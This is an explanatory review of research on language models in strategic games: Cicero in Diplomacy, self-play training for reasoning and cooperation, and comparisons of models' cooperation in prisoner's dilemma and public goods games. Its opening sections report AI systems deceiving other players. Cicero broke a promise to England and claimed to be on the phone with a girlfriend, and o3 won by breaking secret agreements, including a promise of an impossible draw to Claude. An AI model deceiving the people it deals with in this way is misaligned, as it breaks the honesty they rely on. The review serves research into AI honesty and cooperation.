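Meta's team described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. Park, Goldstein and colleagues disputed this in *AI deception* (2024), using Meta's own game records. In one case, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea. It then promised to protect England there, and told Germany once England believed the promise. In another case, Cicero explained being offline for ten minutes by saying that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

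Part of this dispute is about what honesty requires. Cicero's design ties a message to its plan at the moment of sending, but doesn't make it keep to that plan afterwards. It can sincerely announce a move, then find a better one and break its word. S# was more reliable because its selection rule tended to hold it to an arrangement that worked. But a change of plan doesn't explain the North Sea case, if Park and colleagues are right that Cicero had agreed on the attack before it reassured England. Cicero's message about a girlfriend is simpler to explain. Its language model had learned from people's messages, and the planned orders didn't determine what it should say about an absence.

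Selected cases can prove that Cicero deceived people, which is enough to refute a claim that it never did. But they can't show how often it did so, which we would need to know to judge whether it was "largely" honest.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan et al., 2024) analyses what players said and did in two dozen games that the researchers ran between people and Cicero. Cicero consistently outplayed the people, which the researchers attributed to its tactics. It was weaker than people at both persuasion and deception, which makes it look less like a master manipulator. Its high score is also poor evidence that it had learned to cooperate through conversation, because its planner was good enough to win without much help from talking.

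### General-purpose models play Diplomacy

Cicero could only play Diplomacy. By 2025, researchers could have ordinary language models play all seven sides by describing the board to them in text. Duffy and colleagues did this in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) and found that larger models played best, but a model with 24 billion parameters could finish a game without special training. Special training still helps with tactics. In *DipLLM* (2025), Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model for the version without talking, and report that it outplayed Cicero's planner after training on 1.5% as much data.

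The most discussed games came from the media company Every, where Duffy had earlier run games between a range of models. OpenAI's o3 won most often, largely by making secret agreements and breaking them. In one game, it persuaded Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to join a coalition by promising a four-way draw, which the rules did not allow, and later eliminated Claude.

These games are too little evidence to conclude that one model is treacherous and the other trusting. There were few of them, the models played only each other, and newer models have since replaced both. Claude Opus 4 may have kept its agreements because it tended towards honesty, or because it failed to notice that the promised draw was impossible. Its moves would look the same in either case, so they can't show whether the cause was a disposition or a gap in capability.

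## Does training a language model on competitive games help it work with others?

Most of the language models that played Diplomacy had no special training in the game. Since 2024, several teams have trained language models by self-play and then given them a completely different task. Most wanted better mathematical reasoning, and two also tested their models with a partner.

### One model in both seats

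Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a game called Simple Negotiation. Kuhn poker uses only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in a chip and receives one card, then bets another chip or passes. In Simple Negotiation, the players bargain over resources.

On each turn, a program gives the model a description of the game so far and the role it is playing. The model writes out its reasoning and then a move, and the same model then plays the other role from the new position. It is rewarded only at the end of the game, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The two players' rewards always add up to zero, even in the negotiation game, so no deal can reward both players.

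Training then makes a player's responses more likely if that player did better than usual, and less likely if the player did worse. What is usual depends on the role, since moving first in tic-tac-toe is an advantage. The method therefore keeps a running average b of past results for each role in each game, and learns from the difference:

adjusted reward = R − b

where R is the latest result. Suppose the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.3 and the second averages −0.3. A draw then counts as −0.3 for the first player, who normally does better, and as +0.3 for the second. When Liu and colleagues left out the role averages, the model soon stopped writing out its reasoning and gave bare moves, and its scores on reasoning tests fell.

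### Better scores in mathematics

Liu and colleagues tested their models on eight sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, none of which involved games. Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, averaged 34.0% before training and 44.5% after it. A copy trained only on Kuhn poker averaged 43.4%, and one trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model averaged 39.7%.

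The opponent also mattered. A model that trained against one fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, won none of its games early in training and 62.5% near the end, but its reasoning scores stopped improving. Liu and colleagues think it had learned to exploit that opponent. In self-play the opponent improves too, so the model kept winning only slightly more than half its games against a recent version of itself. Training against random moves made the model worse.

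To see what carried over from games to mathematics, the researchers had another model, GPT-4.1, label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems. Late in training, the model being trained worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but 28% of solutions, as one would expect, since fewer mathematics problems call for it. These counts are consistent with the model applying a habit from games to mathematics, but they can't prove that the games caused it.

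The gain depended heavily on the starting model. The two Qwen base models gained about 10 points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, gained 2.0, and a model that had already trained on reasoning problems gained 1.4. Some of the larger gains may come from learning to give complete answers in the expected form, since base models have learned to continue text but haven't been trained further to answer questions.

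The game results show the same pattern. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the base model won an average of 18.7% of its matches across six games, three of which were used for self-play training. After self-play on those three, it won 59.5%, but an instruction-tuned model won 57.6% without any of this training. In the negotiation game, the instruction-tuned model won more often than the self-play model, 46.2% to 33.2%.

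### When the skill stays in the game

A reward for winning doesn't distinguish between reasons for winning. In Kuhn poker, a model can fold because a jack is the lowest card, or because it has listed the possible cases and calculated the expected result of each. Both can lead to the same move and the same reward, but only the second is any use in a mathematics exam. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, tried to reward the second kind of reasoning more. They used the same three games and changed the adjusted reward to

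(R − b) × φ + 0.2 × ψ

GPT-4 grades the model's reasoning, and both new numbers are based on those grades. The first, φ, runs from 0 for reasoning tied to the game to 1 for reasoning in general terms. The second, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the reasoning deepens and adapts as the game goes on. If a win is worth 0.6 before these changes, a player who relied on a rule of thumb (φ = 0, ψ = 0) now learns nothing from it. A player whose reasoning was general and kept developing (φ = 1, ψ = 1) gets 0.8. Oddly, multiplying by φ also cancels the penalty for losing by a rule of thumb, while a player who reasons in general terms and loses still gets the full penalty.

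With this reward, Qwen3-4B-Base answered 60% of the questions correctly on AMC-23, a set of 40 problems from American school competitions. The untrained model got 50%, and a model that Feng and colleagues trained with the original SPIRAL code got 45%, so ordinary self-play appeared to do slight harm on this test. But Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6% for the same starting model on the same test. A gap of 5 points is only two questions out of 40, so chance or differences in how the teams ran the test could explain much of the disagreement. In Feng and colleagues' comparison, SPIRAL training helped considerably on another mathematics test, Minerva Math. The improvement over SPIRAL also depended on GPT-4's judgement of good reasoning, not on the games alone.

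Transfer may also be weak because three games are too few. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to create more zero-sum games by filling in rules within fixed templates. A second model programmed each game again from its description to check that the two versions behaved alike. This produced 26 new games and, with the three originals, 336 variants. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, played these games against itself, and smaller models learned to imitate its reasoning and moves.

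The table shows average scores on 13 reasoning tests after this imitation stage. In every row but the first, the smaller model learned from the same larger one. Mistral-Nemo is an instruction-tuned model.

| Material the model learned from | Qwen3-4B-Base | Mistral-Nemo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 43.1% |
| The three SPIRAL games | 60.6% | 42.7% |
| The larger set of games | 62.5% | 47.9% |
| Reasoning problems without games | 60.8% | 53.7% |
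| The larger set of games, moves only | 28.8% | 8.4% |

Training on the three original games did not help Mistral-Nemo, and ordinary reasoning problems worked better than any games. Qwen improved about as much from the same amount of non-game reasoning material as from the three games, so most of its improvement seems to come from imitating a stronger model's reasoning, whatever the subject.

The last row suggests that learning good moves doesn't by itself help with other tasks. Both models did far worse than before after they were trained on the larger model's moves without its reasoning. Part of that drop may be because a model that has learned to reply with only a move also stops reasoning on a mathematics test.

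Training on more varied games raised Qwen's average from 59.1% with four families of games to 63.5% with 23, with the amount of training material held constant. Self-play after the imitation stage raised the model's score only slightly, from 62.5% to 64.9%. Li and colleagues, like Feng and colleagues, trained only on zero-sum games and measured transfer mainly by a model's own answers to test questions, so neither study shows whether the training affects how a model treats a partner.

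### From tic-tac-toe to a cooperative card game

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) came closer to that question in *MARSHAL* because one of their training games was cooperative. They started from Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model, and trained separate specialists on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Mini Hanabi, as well as a generalist on all three. Mini Hanabi keeps the hints and hidden hands of ordinary Hanabi but has only two colours and two numbers, so the highest score is 4 points. Both players receive the same reward, a point for each card they play correctly.

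Every model, including the two specialists that had trained only to beat an opponent, then played Mini Hanabi with a copy of itself. Each model also played Simple Hanabi, a larger version that none had trained on.

Yuan and colleagues next placed the models in two systems where several agents discuss a question before answering it. In AutoGen, the agents cooperate, with one proposing an answer and another responding to it. In the debate system, one agent defends an answer, another argues against it, and a judge decides. The researchers scored both systems on the same seven sets of questions, mostly in mathematics and science.

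The Hanabi columns below show the percentage of the maximum score, and the last two columns show the average percentage of correct answers.

| Training | Mini Hanabi | Simple Hanabi | AutoGen | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.00 | 13.88 | 79.14 | 72.45 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 50.48 | 29.75 | 80.15 | 75.01 |
| Kuhn poker | 44.98 | 29.35 | 81.54 | 74.54 |
| Tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker | 24.48 | 11.48 | 80.34 | 75.24 |
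| Mini Hanabi | 55.55 | 33.93 | 81.54 | 73.70 |
| All three games | 54.33 | 36.75 | 82.15 | 75.96 |

The tic-tac-toe specialist improved at Mini Hanabi by about 20 points, 80% of the gain from training on Mini Hanabi itself. The poker specialist improved by 15 points. This is the most direct evidence so far that a language model can get better at a cooperative game by practising a competitive one.

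Part of the improvement, though probably not all of it, comes from learning to write shorter answers, which has little to do with cooperation. A model that writes too much before choosing a move breaks the rules of the test, and the pair then scores zero. Training in all three games included a reward for keeping answers short. When Yuan and colleagues removed this reward from the tic-tac-toe training, the share of Mini Hanabi games lost to overlong answers rose from 9.6% to 20.4%, and the average score fell from 50.48 to 38.18. If the games lost this way are left out, the averages would be about 56 with the reward and 48 without it.

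Training on tic-tac-toe or poker alone raised the Mini Hanabi score well above that of the untrained model, but training on both lowered it to 24.48. Yuan and colleagues say that a model trained only on competitive games naturally fails to learn cooperative skills, but this conflicts with the gains they found from training on either game alone. Results may vary a lot by chance between training runs, in which case those gains are uncertain too.

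The training method also made a large difference. In Yuan and colleagues' method, the model learns from the rewards that follow each turn, while SPIRAL gives every turn in a game the same credit. When they trained a model on all three games with SPIRAL's credit method, it scored only 24.93 on Mini Hanabi, even though it had practised that game. Training against a fixed opponent instead of a copy of the model also hurt performance. A poker specialist that had trained only against a perfect player scored zero at Mini Hanabi and lost every game of tic-tac-toe.

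All these Hanabi scores come from pairs of identical models. Self-play agents in the full game did well in such pairs but failed with unfamiliar partners, because they had developed private codes. A language model already trained on human language may be less likely to develop such codes, but the study did not pair its models with people or with different models at Hanabi.

### Answering questions together

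Yuan and colleagues concluded that training on cooperative games helps in cooperative systems, and training on competitive games helps in competitive ones. The AutoGen results give this little support. The model trained only on poker, a competitive game, had the same average score as the model trained only on Hanabi, a cooperative game (81.54). The researchers also argue that cooperative games are necessary for good results in AutoGen, because the model trained on tic-tac-toe and poker averaged only 80.34, compared with 82.15 for the model trained on all three games. But the poker-only model scored higher than 80.34 without any cooperative training.

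The debate results fit the claim better, because both competitive specialists scored higher than the Hanabi specialist. But the gaps are 1.3 and 0.8 points, and a few more correct answers can produce gaps of that size. One of the seven tests, AIME, has only 30 problems, so one extra solution raises a model's overall average by almost half a point.

The largest gain in AutoGen was also on AIME, where the generalist solved 20 problems and the untrained model solved 17, a difference of 10 percentage points. Those three extra problems and two more correct answers on the 40-question AMC test account for about 70% of the rise in the generalist's average. When Yuan and colleagues repeated the generalist training with a model twice the size, its AutoGen average also rose, from 79.68 to 83.58, which makes it less likely that the whole effect is chance.

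A group could give better answers because its members work together better or because each one reasons better. To look for teamwork, the researchers sorted the mistakes models made while debating difficult science questions. After training, failures between agents fell by 11.5%, mainly because the generalist less often drifted off the task or ignored the other agent's contributions. Basic errors such as bad formatting and repetition fell by about 7%. Considering what a partner has written is part of working together, and this analysis is better evidence of it than the overall scores are.

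They also give an example of the Hanabi specialist inferring what a partner means. In the card game, it considered whether a hint about its only red card was a request to play that card. In AutoGen, it inferred that its partner might be unsure, because the partner had given an answer without the word that ends the conversation. The example shows what the skill could look like outside games, but it doesn't show how often the model used it or whether the untrained model did the same.

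Neither system gives an agent a reason to act selfishly. The agents in AutoGen have nothing to divide, and the researchers scored even the debates only on whether the final answer was correct. An agent could do well on all these tests and still refuse to share or give way when that would leave it worse off.

### Bargaining under three kinds of reward

An earlier paper, *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024), used Deal or No Deal, a game in which two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player knows what the items are worth to them but not to the other player. The players exchange messages, then each privately submits a list of the items they will take. If the two lists don't add up to exactly the available items, both players score zero.

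The game can be cooperative or competitive, depending on how the reward treats the other player's items. If your items are worth X to you and the other player's are worth Y to them, your reward is

X + λY

Suppose Ann's share is worth 7 points to her and Bob's is worth 5 to him. When λ is 1, the game is cooperative and both receive 12. When λ is 0, the game is semi-competitive: Ann gets 7 and Bob gets 5. When λ is −1, the game is strictly competitive: Ann gets 2 and Bob gets −2.

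Liao and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 separately under each reward. In each of up to ten rounds, the model played 500 games with a copy of itself, and the researchers then trained it further on the conversations that earned above-average rewards. Sixty online workers, who received a bonus for every point they earned, also played with the cooperative and semi-competitive models.

| | With a copy, before | With a copy, after | With people, before | With people, after |
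|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative: average score** | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |
| **Cooperative: games ending in a deal** | 6.8% | 91.0% | 32.7% | 64.0% |
| **Semi-competitive: average score** | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| **Semi-competitive: games ending in a deal** | 6.8% | 96.4% | 13.3% | 76.5% |

Playing with a copy of itself therefore prepared the model for human partners too, unlike in the early results from the kitchen game and Hanabi. Ten rounds may have been too few for the model to develop habits that only a copy could follow. In the cooperative game, the score with people peaked at 11.6 and had begun to fall before the tenth round, which weakly supports this explanation. Another possible explanation is that a language model has learned from the writing of many different people, so playing with a copy may be more like playing with a varied group.

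Almost all of the improvement came from completing more deals. Before training, GPT-3.5 often invented items, submitted proposals in the wrong form or contradicted what it had just agreed to. In the semi-competitive game with people, it earned roughly 6 points per completed deal both before and after training. When Liao and colleagues counted only games that ended in a deal, scores with people no longer rose from round to round. About half of the semi-competitive games with people still ended without an efficient division, meaning one in which neither player could do better without the other doing worse.

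Training without self-play produced a similar score, which supports this reading. After training only on 300 successful games between people, GPT-3.5 averaged 4.8 with human partners in the semi-competitive game, compared with 4.9 after ten rounds of self-play. GPT-4 scored 4.3 with a copy of itself without either kind of training, so a more capable model would have less to gain from learning how to finish the game.

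The models also became more consistent. In the semi-competitive game, the share of messages that misstated the player's own values, proposed something impossible or broke an agreement fell from 27% to 6%. An earlier study of the same game had found more deception after self-play. The drop could reflect greater competence rather than greater honesty, because the measure counts lies and confusion together and GPT-3.5 was often confused.

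### A private code under strict competition

In the strictly competitive version, the model reached more and more deals with copies of itself but did not improve against GPT-4. In a preliminary test with people, about 95% of games ended without a deal.

In the purely competitive game, where a rational player has little reason to make deals anyway, the model failed because it had learned to write down the items that the *other* player should receive. Suppose Ann and Bob agree to split three books, with two for Ann and one for Bob. If both are copies of the model, Ann writes "one" and Bob writes "two", which adds up to three, so the deal goes through. If Bob is a person, he writes "one" for himself. Ann also writes "one", so a book is left over and both score zero.

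This is a convention, like keeping left in a corridor, and it fails when the other player doesn't share it. Liao and colleagues trace it to the small number of successful games in this version. With so few examples to learn from, the model picked up a habit that happened to work with a copy of itself. The failure is therefore weak evidence that competitive rewards make a model unwilling to cooperate, since a model trying to reach a deal could still write down the wrong numbers.

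The researchers tested each model under the reward it had trained on. They did not test the strictly competitive model in the cooperative game, where its partner's points would have counted in its favour. That test would have shown whether a language model that has learned to beat its partner keeps trying to when they are on the same side.

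## Do models that play strategically well also cooperate?

Researchers can also look for a link between strategic skill and cooperation by testing already trained models on many different games. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, did this with 25 language models from seven developers. The models played 38 standard games in 51,906 trials, most of them ten rounds long.

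Some of these games test what Affonso calls strategic depth. In one, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to average 50 should pick 33. A player who expects them to pick 33 should pick 22, and each further step of reasoning leads to a lower number. Other games test coordination, where players usually do best by making matching choices. Ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, test cooperation.

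### Similar skill, different cooperation

The models had similar scores for coordination and strategic depth, with coefficients of variation of 0.06 and 0.11, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso describes this as a 48-fold difference. The rates are averages over all ten cooperation games, although some of the paper's charts label them as rates for the prisoner's dilemma.

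Comparing a coefficient of variation with a 48-fold range is misleading because the two statistics measure spread differently. The coefficient is the standard deviation divided by the average, so it reflects every model's score. The range depends only on the highest and lowest scores, and it becomes very large when the lowest is near zero. Leaving out GPT-5 Nano alone would shrink it from 48-fold to 11-fold. This table gives both statistics for each measure. The coefficient for cooperation is calculated from the 25 rates that Affonso lists.

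| | Lowest model | Highest model | Highest divided by lowest | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 0.62 | 0.85 | 1.4 | 0.06 |
| Strategic depth | 0.54 | 0.90 | 1.7 | 0.11 |
| Cooperation | 1.5% | 71.5% | 48 | about 0.5 |

By the statistic that counts every model, cooperation varied roughly five to nine times as much as the other two measures. The difference is real but much smaller than the figure of 48 suggests.

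Affonso concludes that nobody can infer how cooperative a model is from capability benchmarks, but does not report a correlation between strategic scores and cooperation rates. Such a correlation would have limited value because the 25 models played at similar levels, so it couldn't show how cooperation differs when one model is far more skilled than another.

Comparing three standard models with their reasoning counterparts comes closer to a direct test. The reasoning version scored higher on strategic depth in all three pairs, but cooperation did not change consistently. It barely changed for Claude Haiku 4.5 (39.8% without reasoning, 39.3% with it) or Gemini 2.5 Flash (28.5% without, 26.5% with). DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, cooperated somewhat more than its standard counterpart, V3 (36.6% versus 31.0%).

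### The models faced different opponents

Sixteen of the models, mostly cheaper ones, played against one another, against copies of themselves, and against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. The other nine, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only against the fixed strategies. The difference in opponents affects the results because most of the models reciprocate cooperation. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent cooperated, but only 4.5% of the time after its opponent defected.

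In Affonso's counts, opponents of Opus 4.6 cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds, while opponents of Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper Anthropic model, cooperated in 50%. If Haiku's opponents had cooperated as often as Opus's, and Haiku had responded to them as it did before, it would have cooperated about 14 percentage points more often, which is almost half of the 32-point gap between the two models' cooperation rates. This estimate is rough because a model that cooperates also encourages some opponents to cooperate.

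Unfriendly opponents can't explain GPT-5 Nano's result, however. It cooperated only 2.1% of the time even when its opponent had just cooperated.

### Three ways to play the last round

The instructions told the models how many rounds they would play. Backward induction implies that two perfectly rational players would defect throughout, but even a player who wants a good reputation has no further use for it in the last round. Affonso found three patterns, which these models illustrate:

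| Cooperation rate | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Opus 4.6 behaved much the same in the last round as in the one before. Since it nearly always retaliated, many of its last-round defections were probably responses to an opponent's defection. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated about as often as Opus in round nine, then always defected in the last round. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, defecting only in the last round against a partner who always cooperates earns 32 points instead of 30 and leaves the partner with 27. GPT-5 Nano defected from the start.

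People cooperate in roughly 10–20% of last rounds, so Opus cooperated far more often than people do. Affonso suggests that Opus may value cooperation for its own sake, and notes that it mentions fairness in its written reasoning even in round ten. But Affonso concedes that Opus may just not be inclined to apply backward induction to such decisions. Testing that explanation would require checking whether Opus can say which last move earns the most points. Not all the stronger Claude models show the same pattern, since Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation rate fell from 60.9% in round nine to 32.2% in round ten.

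Gemini's sudden change is easier to interpret because its written reasoning often mentioned trust and reputation through round nine, then turned to strategy and defection. The model evidently took into account that the last round was different. A test that stopped after nine rounds, or did not announce the end, would not have revealed this.

### Opposite trends at OpenAI and Google

Affonso also compared successive small models from the same developer, which had all faced the same opponents. Among OpenAI's models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

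The paper describes OpenAI's decline as 33-fold, but that figure compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, a smaller class of model. From one Mini model to the next, the decline is eightfold. Larger models complicate both trends. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only 35.7% of the time, down from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Affonso attributes the differences to each developer's later training, since all the models learned from similar text at first. This is plausible, but the experiment can't show which change in training was responsible. Knowing the developer doesn't reliably predict a model's result either, because OpenAI's models alone ranged from 1.5% to 53.7%. Newer models have since replaced those in the study, and the trends were too uneven to say much about how the new ones would play.

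### The public goods game

The public goods game extends the prisoner's dilemma to a group. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested ten models on a version with four players, who start with 100 points each. Each player either keeps the points or puts all of them into a shared pool. The pool then doubles, and all four players split it equally, whether or not they contributed.

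If k of the other three players contribute, your total is:

- if you contribute: 200(k + 1)/4 = 50k + 50
- if you keep your points: 100 + 200k/4 = 50k + 100

Whatever the others do, a player ends up 50 points better off by keeping their points than by contributing them. But each player ends with 200 points if all four contribute, and with only 100 if nobody does. If just one player keeps their points, that player ends with 250 and the others with 150 each.

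Li and Shirado did not tell the models whether more rounds would follow. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. When the researchers asked it to write 15 steps of reasoning first, it contributed in 33. Asking it to review and revise its first answer reduced contributions by 57.7%.

They also compared pairs of models with and without built-in reasoning. The table shows the percentage of trials in which each model cooperated.

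| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |
| Qwen3-30B → extended thinking | 100 → 0 | 64 → 0 |

Reasoning reduced cooperation in every comparison, but by very different amounts. With reasoning on, Qwen stopped cooperating altogether, while Claude hardly changed. Those two comparisons each used one model with its reasoning mode off and on, whereas GPT-4o and o1 may also differ in other ways. Reasoning had a less consistent effect on whether models paid to punish unfair players. OpenAI's o1 punished less than GPT-4o, but DeepSeek R1 needed a better offer than V3 did to accept a split.

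### Groups with reasoning models

Defecting could still be the better choice if it earned more over many rounds. Li and Shirado therefore put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four for ten rounds and showed every player the earlier choices and earnings. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for all-o1 groups. These totals appear to count a group's gain over keeping all its points, which can be at most 4,000.

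In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o at first because it benefited from contributions it didn't match. GPT-4o then contributed less too, and its contributions fell faster in groups with more copies of o1. A reasoning model could therefore earn more than the rest of its group but less than it would have if everyone had contributed.

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar finding by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025). In that experiment, players had 20 tokens and could choose whether to join a group whose members could punish and reward one another. Llama-3.3-70B, which has no built-in reasoning mode, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. o1-mini chose that group only 28% of the time, while Llama chose it up to 99%.

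Li and Shirado suggest that competition might be part of the cause. Developers often train and evaluate reasoning on tasks that resemble contests, such as board games and exams, and models may then behave competitively in social situations. The experiments did not test this, since they compared finished models without varying the training tasks. Exams are also a weak example of a contest, because one student's correct answer does not lower another's score.

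### Can larger models cooperate more and reasoning models less?

Affonso's results seem to point the other way, because larger models from the same generation often cooperated more. GPT-4.1 Nano cooperated 15.1% of the time, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5% and the full GPT-4.1 53.7%. The full model faced easier opponents, but the order was the same after an opponent cooperated, with rates of 35.0%, 62.9% and 72.2%.

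Both findings could be true, because size and written reasoning are separate variables. A larger model may respond better to a partner's cooperation, while a reasoning step may draw attention to the extra points from defecting. But this doesn't explain why reasoning made so little difference to cooperation in Affonso's three pairs. DeepSeek V3 and R1 appear in both studies, and R1 cooperated less than V3 in one and more in the other.

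The length of the game may explain part of the disagreement. Careful calculation favours defection in a single round, but over ten rounds a partner's goodwill can be worth more than the gain from defecting once. Repetition alone isn't enough to produce cooperation, though, since groups of o1 still contributed only about 20% of the time over ten rounds.

The aim of a model's reasoning probably matters too. In one of Li and Shirado's examples, GPT-4o listed the consequences of each choice and then looked for the one that best served its own interest. A model could use the same ability for a different aim, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows that a model can reason at length and still contribute. Reasoning may therefore make a model pursue more strongly whatever aim it thinks the game has, much as extra capacity made small networks more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. No experiment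 described so far has changed the aim while holding the reasoning constant.

### High scores and poor partners

Tests of older models show that a model can score well in a cooperation game by being a bad partner. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two earlier OpenAI models in two-player games of ten rounds. Each model's score was the points it earned as a share of the most it could have earned. GPT-4 scored 87% in prisoner's dilemma-type games, but only 80% in a family of games where the players prefer different outcomes.

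In their prisoner's dilemma, each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the other got 0. GPT-4 cooperated throughout with a partner who always cooperated. When a partner defected in the first round and then cooperated for the remaining nine, GPT-4 never cooperated again. It earned 90 points and the partner earned 10. If it had cooperated in those nine rounds, it would have earned 72 and the partner 82.

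GPT-4's refusal to forgive therefore raised its score, and the researchers found that it took its partner's expected behavior into account. When they told it in advance that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round. It began to cooperate again when they mentioned instead that the other player sometimes makes mistakes.

The other game, Battle of the Sexes, is like two friends wanting to meet but preferring different places. If both players choose the same option, the one who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If they choose differently, both get nothing. People often solve this by taking turns. Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a simple program that alternated between the options, but GPT-4 kept choosing the option that gave it more points, so the two matched in only half the rounds.

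In this case, GPT-4's inflexibility lowered both players' scores. Over ten rounds, it earned 50 points and its partner earned 35, whereas each would have earned 85 by taking turns. A skilled player would therefore have taken turns even if it were purely selfish.

GPT-4 could predict the program's moves but did not use those predictions. It coordinated better when Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. When it played with people, the same instruction led to more successful coordination, and both players cooperated more often. The people were also more likely to believe they were playing with a person. An extra reasoning step can therefore help cooperation when it makes the model consider its partner.

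### Replacing two words

Measured cooperation rates can also depend on details unrelated to the payoffs. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026), four open models played 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with copies of themselves. The three larger models, with 32 to 72 billion parameters, cooperated in every round when they answered directly. Llama-3-8B, the smallest, cooperated in only 2% of rounds.

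The researchers then changed the description step by step. They removed a sentence that stated the equilibrium, removed the game's name and rescaled the payoffs. The larger models still cooperated in about 90% of rounds or more. But when the researchers renamed the actions from "Cooperate" and "Defect" to "Circle" and "Square", their cooperation fell to between 36% and 52%, although the incentives had not changed. Llama-3-8B, by contrast, cooperated in 51% of rounds after the game's name was removed, and in every round after the payoffs were also rescaled. With the neutral labels, its rate fell to 72%.

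The wording had therefore determined much of the behaviour. In six newly generated social dilemmas with neutral labels, the larger models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time, so their earlier perfect record did not show a general willingness to accept a lower score to help a partner. They had not mastered game theory either. Across 48 new games of different types, the best model came close to an equilibrium in only 42%, and Llama-3-70B in none.

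Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also measured which action Llama-3-8B favoured after each of its 32 layers. With the original words, it favoured defecting through most of the layers, but the probability of cooperating rose to 95% near the end, then fell to 39% at the last layer. With the neutral labels, the late rise disappeared. By adjusting a single internal quantity, they could move the probability of cooperating from 0% to 92.5%.

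They also claim that the size of the last-layer drop matches how three models behave when they reason step by step. This argument fails because they read Llama-3-70B's score of 0.00 as full cooperation, when the paper defines that score as constant defection. Llama-3-70B thus went from always cooperating to almost never cooperating once it wrote out its reasoning, which agrees with Li and Shirado's findings.

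The problem with labels mainly affects experiments that ask a model whether it wants to "cooperate", because that word makes the good answer obvious. It doesn't undermine the studies by Affonso and by Akata and colleagues, which used arbitrary letters for the actions, or the one by Li and Shirado, which used "Option A" and "Option B".

### A longer memory

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu and colleagues varied how many past rounds a model could see. Copies of seven open models played four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds. The instructions said that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another and asked the models to aim for high long-run rewards. Under these conditions, cooperation is easy to justify as a strategy. Suppose a partner plays grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other player defects and then always defecting. With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, steady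 cooperation with that partner earns an expected 300 points, compared with 104 for defecting from the start.

Even so, a longer history reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the other ten, cooperation stayed at 95% or above. In one of the largest declines, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it could see two past rounds, but in 20.6% when it could see 80.

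To test whether a long record confuses a model simply because of its length, the researchers kept 80 rounds of a game about trust in view but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially, so the record's content mattered more than its length. An early defection stays visible for many rounds, and a model that keeps responding to it prevents trust from recovering.

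Written reasoning often made the decline in cooperation worse. With 80 visible rounds, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round of one game when it gave only its decision, but in 6.9% of rounds when it reasoned first. The researchers chose the most difficult game for each model in this comparison, so the effect may not usually be this large.

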